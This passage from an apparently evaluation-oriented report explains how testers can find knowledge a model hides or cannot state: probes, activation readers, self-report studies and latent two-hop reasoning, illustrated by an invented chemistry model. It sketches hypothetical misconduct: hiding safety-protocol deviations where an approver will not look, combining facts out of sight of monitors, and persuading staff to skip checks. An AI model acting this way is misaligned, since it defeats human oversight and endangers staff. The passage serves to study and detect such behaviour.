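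Subtracting a single number, about 2.93, from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For example, if the margins were 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for a spoiled one, the model would say YES to both. The corrected margins would be 0.47 and −0.43, which give the right answers. The researchers chose the number using 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Subtracting the median margin worked just as well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mainly because it moved the average margin to about zero.

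The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3. The first two result columns are AUCs and the last two are percentages of correct answers.

| Parameters | Probe | Output margin | Written answer | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.96 | 0.89 | 50% | 81% |
| 4 billion | 0.99 | 0.98 | 93% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0.99 | 0.98 | 85% | 94% |

The largest model's written answers scored worse than the middle-sized model's because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. The chemistry model's lists of reagents could be the same kind of failure. A regulator could check by ignoring the written replies and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the correct and incorrect answers.

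### When neither the probe nor the margin finds anything

The researchers classified knowledge as "miscalibrated" if the margin contained it but the answers did not show it, "concealed" if the probe detected more of it than the margin did, and "undetected" if neither found it. Their example of undetected knowledge was a set of maze problems that took four to six steps, on which the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. They described this result as their method indicating absence.

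That reading has some support. The probe scored 0.70 on easier mazes, which took two or three steps, so it could detect an answer that the model had partly worked out. Its failure on harder mazes is therefore better evidence than the failure of a probe that had never worked on mazes.

But the result does not rule out knowledge that only a non-linear classifier could read, or that appears at another layer or token, so the knowledge is better described as undetected than absent. The score of 0.58 may not be a failure either. If the researchers tested the probe on 1,600 independent trials, half of each kind, 0.58 is more than five standard errors above chance, and the activations probably contained a faint signal. The maze result also covers only what the model works out before it writes anything. On the logic questions, letting the smallest model reason at length raised its accuracy to 90%,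 and the same might help with mazes.

### How much knowledge is really hidden

The 40% average gap between probes and output, described earlier, suggests that a great deal of knowledge is missing from models' output, but the experiment with logic questions suggests that much less is missing. The probe's AUC was higher than the margin's by 0.076 in the smallest model and by only about 0.01 in the other two. Both findings may be right, because the experiment used synthetic logic questions and the 40% gap came from factual ones.

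A probe can also score well without finding anything that isn't visible in the text. The same researchers had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a simple baseline that used ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the baseline scored 0.95 and the probe 0.82. The models usually failed by writing fragments, so the errors were easy to see in the text.

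Researchers also disagree about whether a model's activations reveal if it is about to answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* reports that probes could predict this from the question alone, and did so better than methods that treat the model as a black box. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tried to predict one model's success from a different model's activations. On their full test sets, this worked about as well as using the first model's own activations. The probes could succeed without information found only in those activations because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones.

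Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In mathematics there was no advantage. Nonlinear classifiers gave similar results. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) add in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. False answers that drew on the model's learned associations looked much like correct ones inside the network.

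Other results point to a large gap. Armstrong and colleagues tested five models and found that choosing answers by a direction in the models' internal states was up to 32 percentage points more accurate on factual tests than using output probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, the advantage was 38 to 52 points. However, a direction learned from factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, so a tester would need labelled examples of the relevant kind of question to get this benefit.

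Researchers therefore still disagree about how much hidden knowledge models have, but even the sceptical findings do not support a developer's claim that knowledge is absent. Evidence that some probes succeed for the wrong reasons does not show how often probes miss knowledge that is there.

### Models that describe activations in words

A newer method uses one language model to describe another's activations. *Activation Oracles* trains a model, usually a copy of the one under study, to answer questions about recorded activations inserted at placeholder positions in its prompt. A tester can then ask about any subject in plain English without training a new probe each time.

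Such a reader may answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activations. Researchers fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, then used two reading methods to try to recover these facts from its activations. When both the names and the facts were made up, neither method got any answers right. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, one method's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the facts the model had learned. In a follow-up, the researchers taught the reader facts of the same kind, and it still scored zero. A simple linear probe averaged 25%, where guessing would give 10%, so the activations did contain some of the information.

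Readers can invent details too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a text about an awards ceremony, for which a reader might supply the wrong date or host. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes readers that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that the descriptions come with no measure of confidence. Their best estimates of confidence came from having the reader score each possible answer. Without a list of possible answers, the best method was to check how far twenty sampled descriptions agreed. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a reader's failure to find psychology in the chemistry model, unless that reader has found similar facts in similar models.

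### Probing the chemistry model

The company could train a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to chemistry questions, then apply it to four-option questions about psychology. Because probes transfer poorly, it should first test the probe on another subject that the model knows, such as the company's own purchasing rules. It should also repeat the whole procedure on a comparison model that never saw the documents. If the probe does equally well there, its success probably comes from the wording of the options.

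Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe ranks the correct option first for 60% of the stored facts that every earlier method missed, and for 25% of facts the model never learned. After fine-tuning failed, the regulator was 7% sure that the model had stored the fact. If the probe also fails, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, and the regulator should be about 4% sure. If the probe succeeds, the regulator should be about 15% sure, which is far from proof because guessing picks the correct option a quarter of the time.

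### Why a probe cannot look for a concept nobody has thought of

Training a probe means adjusting its weights until its output matches the labels. Whoever supplies the labels must already understand the concept well enough to sort examples by it. A tester who has never heard of confirmation bias cannot label texts for it, and so cannot train a probe to find it.

Some methods need fewer labels. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) looks for the option that a model recognises as correct in a multiple-choice question. The method normally learns from questions that the model has answered correctly, but it can also work without labels by finding the main direction in which the activations for the options differ. A known risk of unlabelled methods is that they pick up whatever feature of the text is most prominent. The study reduces this risk by comparing options within the same question.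 But a person still has to write the question and the options, so even without an answer key, the method depends on someone already having the relevant concept.

A probe cannot find a concept that no one has named, because training the probe requires labeled examples. The chemistry model may have learned, from thousands of laboratory reports, that ordering results in a certain way makes readers less likely to check them. If no psychologist has described this effect, no one can label examples of it, and every probe on the regulator's list could miss it even if the model uses it in every report. Researchers have used other methods to extract unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, so an unnamed concept may still be found without a probe.

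## Skills a model uses but cannot describe

A model that orders its results so that readers check them less is using a skill, though it may be unable to state the rule it follows. People have skills like this too. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is true, such as that Paris is in France, from knowing *how* to do something, such as swim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers since Ryle's 1949 book have held that the two are largely independent. One of Ryle's arguments is a regress. If acting intelligently always required first thinking about the relevant facts, nobody could ever begin, because that thinking can also be done intelligently or stupidly and so would require earlier thinking.

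The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". For example, he could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

In a similar experiment in the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters such as TPTXVS, which looked random but followed rules about which letters could come next. He then told them that there were rules, without saying what they were, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed them. The participants did better than chance but could not state the rules. Other psychologists later argued that they had remembered common groups of two or three letters instead of learning the rules. On either account, an examiner who only asked for the rules would have concluded that the participants had learned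 nothing.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Language models can also do things that they describe wrongly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and produces a sum near 92.
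- The other path works out the last digit. One component responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and it leads to a sum ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results to get the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the computation again for this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The model correctly reported adding 6 and 9, but it left out the estimate and included a carrying step that the researchers did not find.

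Researchers in earlier experiments trained models to keep a secret, but nobody had trained Claude to hide its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote in its training text, and that its method of adding developed separately because it produced correct answers.

The model also adds without being asked. The component for 6 plus 9 becomes active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, because 1959 plus 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the component affects the output, but the evidence that the model does not carry digits when it adds is weaker, because the tracing method misses much of what happens inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues say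 the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Learned behaviour that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe behaviour that they learned only from examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of, for instance, risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The examples never named the tendency, but the models could afterwards report it with significant accuracy (summarised in Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Interpretability*). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another model from the same work, which was trained on insecure code and could then state, "The code I write is insecure".

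Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more exact, the numerical weights behind their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices, calculated the weights these choices implied, and separately asked the models to report the weights.

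The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Without the fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat cannot explain the result. When the researchers also trained the models to report the weights correctly for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

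A model's descriptions of itself can also change when further training changes its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models in a way that made them behave harmfully, then reversed the effect with more training. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the initial fine-tuning than before it or after the reversal.

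### How much models know about themselves in general

These experiments tested behaviour that researchers had recently trained into the models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested behaviour that models already had, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine sets of tests and twelve models or model settings, including some of the strongest then available. They compared each model's predictions of how often it would behave in a certain way with how often it did so across different situations.

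When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a higher correlation with their behaviour, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves had a higher one still, at 0.35. The models therefore seem to have been describing how AI systems usually behave. They also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

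Other evidence is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a study in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even though the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

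A regulator who asks the chemistry model whether it adapts its reports to the staff should therefore give little weight to a "no". A "yes" would not prove that it does, because the model might be repeating claims about AI systems from its training data.

### What decides whether a description succeeds

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that the form of the question affects whether a model reveals what it has learned. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model left out all five for 4% of dishes before training and for about 90% afterwards. But when Agarwal asked it to list what it would avoid, it named on average 0.48 of the five ingredients before training, 0.16 after training by imitation and 0.07 after reinforcement learning.

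The model did much better when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish. In 87.8% of cases, its answers correctly predicted whether it would leave out a given ingredient, compared with 77.4% for guesses based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. Some of this advantage may come from knowing, for example, that Scandinavian salmon dishes rarely contain soy sauce.

The training may have made the list hard to produce by discouraging the model from writing the ingredients' names at all. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the share of answers that correctly included at least one of the five fell from 93% to 36% after imitation and 14% after reinforcement. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble listing garlic as something it avoids. Adding 20 examples of correct lists to the training data did not help.

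These results suggest that a model is more likely to describe its behaviour accurately under three conditions, although nobody has tested all the possible causes together. First, the training text contains words that fit the behaviour. People often write about being cautious or taking risks, but hardly anyone writes about adding numbers by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. Second, training has not suppressed the words the model would need. Third, the model has had practice at giving accurate descriptions, as in Plunkett and colleagues' second experiment, but Agarwal's 20 examples were not enough.

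The chemistry model's training documents contain few words for what people think and feel, so if it had learned a skill in dealing with readers, it would probably be worse at describing that skill than a general-purpose model. Its failure to answer questions about psychology is therefore weak evidence that it lacks such a skill.

### Models that state a rule and fail to apply it

Models also often fail to use concepts they can define. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time. They failed 40% of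 the time when producing an example, and equally often when editing one.

The same gap appears in questions about what people know and do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and a shopper called Mary takes it to the till. Each story has three questions, each with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows results for three of the models tested.

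| Question | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Mary know about the mould? | 98.5% | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? | 64.4% | 67.0% | 49.5% |
| She paid. Was that reasonable? | 40.0% | 24.9% | 15.3% |

All three models could nearly always say what the person in the story knew, but they often failed to use this to predict or judge what the person did. They did much better when the prompt included their own answer about what the person knew, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rising from 67.0% to 96.9%. Newer models may do better without this help.

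Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar improvement in Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on the second question rose from 28.9% to 63.2% with a reminder. But the gap is sometimes reversed. On a different set of tests, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about how a character's state of mind changes between scenes than on questions about what that state of mind was.

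Neither kind of test can therefore replace the other, because asking only for facts can miss a skill, and looking only for skilled behaviour can miss facts that the model would use if given a cue.

### A task for the chemistry model

Suppose the chemistry model fails every question about psychology but still adjusts its explanations to what a reader has misunderstood. A tester could look for this skill with a task that appears to be only about chemistry.

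In an invented story, a technician named Ana fills a flask with ethanol. A colleague later replaces the ethanol with hexane, which does not mix with water. Ana adds water and sees the liquid separate into two layers. The tester asks the model to explain the separation to Ana in no more than 25 words.

In one version of the story, Ana watches her colleague replace the ethanol with hexane, and in the other she is at lunch. The chemistry is identical, but Ana needs different explanations. If she saw the change, the model only has to tell her that hexane and water do not mix. If she missed it, she still believes that the flask contains ethanol, which does mix with water, so the model has to tell her that the contents have changed for its explanation to be useful. The word limit makes it harder for the model to include everything in both explanations.

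The tester then shows graders both explanations, without the stories, and asks them to pick the one written for the Ana who was at lunch. If the model has not adjusted its explanations, the graders will be right about half the time. If they pick correctly for 140 of 200 different stories, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is less than one in ten million.

The task needs four controls:

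- **A version that breaks the link between the wording and the belief.** The model might react to the word "lunch" without keeping track of what Ana believes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a shortcut of this kind in an experiment that seemed to show that models could report on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. In the chemistry task, the tester can add a version in which Ana is at lunch but reads about the change in the logbook when she returns. The model should treat her like the Ana who watched.
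- **A version that changes the chemistry.** The colleague uses toluene, which does not mix with water either, and the tester checks that the explanation names the right solvent. If the model gets this wrong, it may be failing because it cannot handle the format.
- **A version that states the belief.** The tester adds the sentence "Ana thinks the flask contains ethanol." If the model adjusts its explanation only when it sees this sentence, it can use a belief that somebody points out but has not shown that it can infer one.
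- **Other models that have the skill.** If general-purpose models that are good at fitting explanations to readers also fail the task, the chemistry model's failure means little.

If the model still succeeds under these controls, that would show it can infer what a reader wrongly believes and write text to correct it, even if it has never stated a psychological fact. This would refute the claim that it knows nothing about human psychology, but it would not show that the model can flatter or pressure the staff. The company's rewritten claim includes a more direct test of that, which is whether the model can talk staff out of a safety check. But that test tells the model to persuade someone, whereas the flask task can reveal an adjustment the model makes without being asked.

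If the model fails, the regulator needs a separate estimate for the skill, because the 4% figure from the previous section was the probability that the model had stored one particular fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator is initially 50% sure that the model has the skill, that the task detects it in 80% of models that have it, and that 5% of models without it pass by luck. A failure would lower the regulator's estimate to about 17%. That may be too low, because the 80% would come from general-purpose models, and a model that learned about readers only from laboratory reports might show the skill only there. The tester should therefore also write some of the stories as entries in the kind of report the model was built to produce.

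## Separately learned facts that combine under a new question

The searches described so far look for one fact or skill at a time, so they can miss knowledge that follows only from combining two facts. In an invented example, according to one of the chemistry company's memos, Dr Weiss, who approves synthesis reports, never reads the appendix. A style guide allows authors to list deviations from the safety protocol in the appendix. A tester who checked for each fact separately would find nothing alarming, but a model that combines them knows where to report a deviation so that Dr Weiss will not see it.

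A two-hop question is one that requires two linked facts to answer. In latent composition, a model combines separately learned facts internally, without writing out an intermediate step. Staff who supervise the model by reading its written reasoning would therefore not see it combine them. Researchers have repeatedly reported that models cannot do this, or can barely do it, but later experiments have overturned several of those reports.

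### What a two-hop question requires of the network

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers produced. A model that has to answer without writing out its reasoning must identify Lennon in one layer and look up his spouse in a later one. If it can look up the spouse only in its early layers, it identifies Lennon too late to use that lookup. The same model can still answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", because that question supplies the name from the start. Writing out the reasoning also solves the problem, because the model can then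 read the name "John Lennon" as new input.

A transformer may therefore have to learn a fact twice, once for each position in a two-hop question. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found support for this by measuring how much of a model's storage capacity such questions use. When the model wrote out its reasoning, learning each fact once was enough.

The order in which facts become readable across a model's layers seems to be less strict for longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded the activations of two models as they answered questions with two to four hops. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many associated facts at once and then selects among them. They did not find this reversal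 on two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B also got 41% of two-hop questions wrong even when it could answer both underlying questions separately.

### The "two-hop curse"

The AI researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans designed a test that models could not pass by remembering the answer. They invented 693 sets of three linked names. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For some of the sets, they also trained the models on worked examples of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. They then asked two-hop questions about the other sets, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

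The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, so they had learned the facts. When they had to answer at once, they scored 0% and gave the correct answer no more probability than a random one. The researchers tried two ways of helping, and neither worked. One forced the model to store the facts needed first in earlier layers. The other rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in its activations.

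The paper's 2024 title was *The two-hop curse* (as cited in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 subtitle stated that models taught two linked facts do not learn the conclusion that follows from them. This claim had better evidence than most claims that a model lacks knowledge, because the researchers had shown that the models knew both facts and had tried to repair the failure.

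But the failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. In another experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about invented people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one, such as who created Nadia's favorite programming language. The model had never seen such a question about these people, yet it answered about 20% correctly without writing out its reasoning. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

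Llama 3 8B also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence that the model combined the facts, because it may just have learned to associate Russ with Showing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, cite a later version of the paper with a more cautious title, *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*. In that version, the researchers call language models "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning and warn that artificial experiments can produce misleading failures. The earlier claim has persisted after the revision, since Karmim and colleagues were still citing the paper by its first title in June 2026.

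### Correct answers that need no composition

Misleading successes are also common. Suppose a model correctly says that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It may have worked out that the year was 1984, or it may only have seen her name and "United States" together in many documents. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test were open to such shortcuts.

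One study tested 41 models on 7,232 questions that each required combining two facts. It left out any question whose subject and answer appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents, and it counted only questions where the model knew both facts. The best models answered over 80% correctly when the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year.

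Roughly 96% of the questions linked facts through a year, so a single average would have made the models look barely able to combine facts and hidden a type of question they usually answered correctly. Someone who tests the chemistry model needs to report results separately for each kind of link.

### Two and three hops in frontier models

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who also led the study of password-locked models, published results from a new set of questions about real facts. One asked which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose unrelated facts to make shortcuts unlikely, and a model that always gave the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

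Some prompts added filler (text with no useful content) after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions at its best setting. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question asking for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Those questions are easy for models that can reason, and Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of them right when it could reason, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably not using hidden reasoning.

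Filler gives a transformer more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. An earlier experiment replaced models' written reasoning with rows of full stops and found no benefit, which suggested that ordinary models could not use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes Greenblatt's results as overturning that view, and confirms that filler helps across several tasks, models and types of filler. The benefit grows with longer filler, levels off, and then shrinks. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. Few testers would think to add 300 meaningless numbers to a prompt, but without them a test would have missed nearly half of Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop ability.

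### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023 Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. To make this testable, Gao posted two questions on the prediction market Manifold. The easier one was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

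The harder task was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction was wrong on both counts.

Claude failed all 128 attempts, so by the rule of three its success rate on this question is below about 2.3%, but that limit does not extend to other questions of this type. On a larger set of similar questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 7.3% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 36% right. A tester who tried only this question, and only on Claude, would have wrongly concluded that models could not answer questions of this type.

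### Why small models still fail

Other experiments show that models often fail to combine two facts even when they have learned both. Karmim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in texts that combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, the models recalled up to 97% of single facts but answered only 1 to 2% of questions that required combining two facts, whatever else was in the training data. For people who had also appeared in combined texts, the best mixture of texts raised the score on these two-fact questions to 76%. The models needed combined texts that left out the friend's name, and texts that named the friend did not help by themselves.

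Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if it has seen those people in combined texts. That seems too strong, because a model combined facts about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who had never appeared in such a text. Zhang and colleagues' results offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts, then tested it on new pairs of facts. They repeated the experiment with a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers twice.

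| First fact from the group used in two-hop training? | Second fact from that group? | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeded | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model's lower layers found the bridge entity in every case, but its upper layers failed when they had to use a second fact that training had never required them to use in this way. The upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, but not to look up that fact. The looped model can use the same layers for both lookups.

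On this account, Llama 3 8B could combine a new fact about Nadia with an old fact about Scala because its original training had probably given it practice at using the old fact as a second step. The isolated people in Karmim and colleagues' study had only other isolated people as friends, so the model had never practised using the second fact in this way. Frontier models have seen well-known facts in a huge variety of texts, which may be why they can combine many of them. Nobody can check this directly, because the developers do not disclose their training data. Greenblatt's evidence on this explanation is mixed. On a set of questions about better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

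Model size and the amount of training also seem to affect how well a model combines facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to eight billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens. The two-hop test put all the facts in the prompt. It gave the birth years of three people, and for a second group of three it stated only which member of the first group shared each person's birth year. It then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Yet all the models were nearly perfect at repeating a birth year stated directly in the prompt.

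Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the skill, and Greenblatt's results show that some have. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when given tables of the relevant facts and several repetitions of the question. Longer chains are likely to remain harder. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers it needs grows in proportion to the number of hops.

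A model can also lose its ability to combine facts as training continues. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed looped transformers that answered almost all two-hop questions when trained only to predict the answers. When they trained the same design to predict every token, which is how developers train language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts. Tests of single facts would not have shown either change. A developer who tests whether a model can combine facts therefore has to repeat the test after further training.

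### Facts that no training document states

Models can also combine evidence from many documents, none of which contains the answer. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and cities the model knew. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris, without written reasoning or any of the distances in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general result that models learned a hidden concept from examples that were each too weak to identify it, and then used the concept in new tasks.

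This ability is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training that is not in the prompt. In an early example, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German. When prompted to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

Later work has found related effects in other settings. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, models reported the weights behind their choices. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to give bird names from the 19th century, and that began to behave in general as if it were living then. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites studies in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after seeing which sources agreed with their other training examples.

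These studies show that a model can learn a fact that its training documents never state, so searching the documents for that fact can find nothing. The studies mostly involve fine-tuning on many examples that point to the same conclusion, and they do not show that a model will notice a pattern in a few scattered sentences. The chemistry company's incident reports, for example, might record the time of each safety check and who skipped it. A model trained on thousands of these reports could learn that people skip more checks near the end of a shift, even if this is not written in any report.

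### Counting the combinations

With *n* separate facts, the number of pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

This is about half of *n*². Suppose the chemistry model has learned 10,000 facts about its laboratories and their staff. There are then about 50 million pairs, and a tester who asked about one pair per second would need 19 months to test them all. There are about 167 billion combinations of three facts.

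Most pairs have nothing to do with each other. In a two-hop question, the first fact has to lead to something that the second fact is about. If the model knows *d* facts about each thing, the number of chains with *k* hops is roughly:

*n* × *d*^(*k* − 1)

Zhang and colleagues' invented world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. These 40,000 facts form about 800,000 two-hop chains and 16 million three-hop chains. A tester who asked about every fact separately would not have tested any of the chains. Facts can also combine without forming a chain. Gao's easier question links uranium to Euler only by adding two numbers, and any two numerical facts can combine in that way.

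Random sampling can miss many pairs that the model can combine. If a tester draws 3,000 of the 50 million pairs at random and the model combines none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share it can combine. That could still be 50,000 pairs, and just one, such as the two sentences about Dr Weiss, might be enough to undermine the company's safety argument.

### Looking for combinations in the chemistry model

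The tester should therefore work backwards from conclusions that would do harm, such as where to put a deviation so that the person approving the report will miss it. For each conclusion, the tester should search the company's documents for pairs of facts that imply it, then ask the model a question that needs both facts. The tester should start with pairs from the same document, because models combine those more readily, and then try pairs whose second fact appears in many different documents. Each question should be asked with and without filler, and also repeated several times in the prompt.

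The model might fail because it never learned one of the facts, so the tester also has to ask about each fact separately. The test needs a comparison with pairs of chemistry facts that are about as common in the documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model combines 60 of 300 chemistry pairs and none of 300 pairs about the staff, although it knows every fact separately. That would be good evidence that it does not readily combine the facts about people the tester chose. If it combines none of the chemistry pairs either, the model may lack the skill, or the test may be unable to detect it. Neither result would cover harmful conclusions the tester had not thought of, or a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

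## Knowledge worked out at the time of use, with reasoning, tools or search

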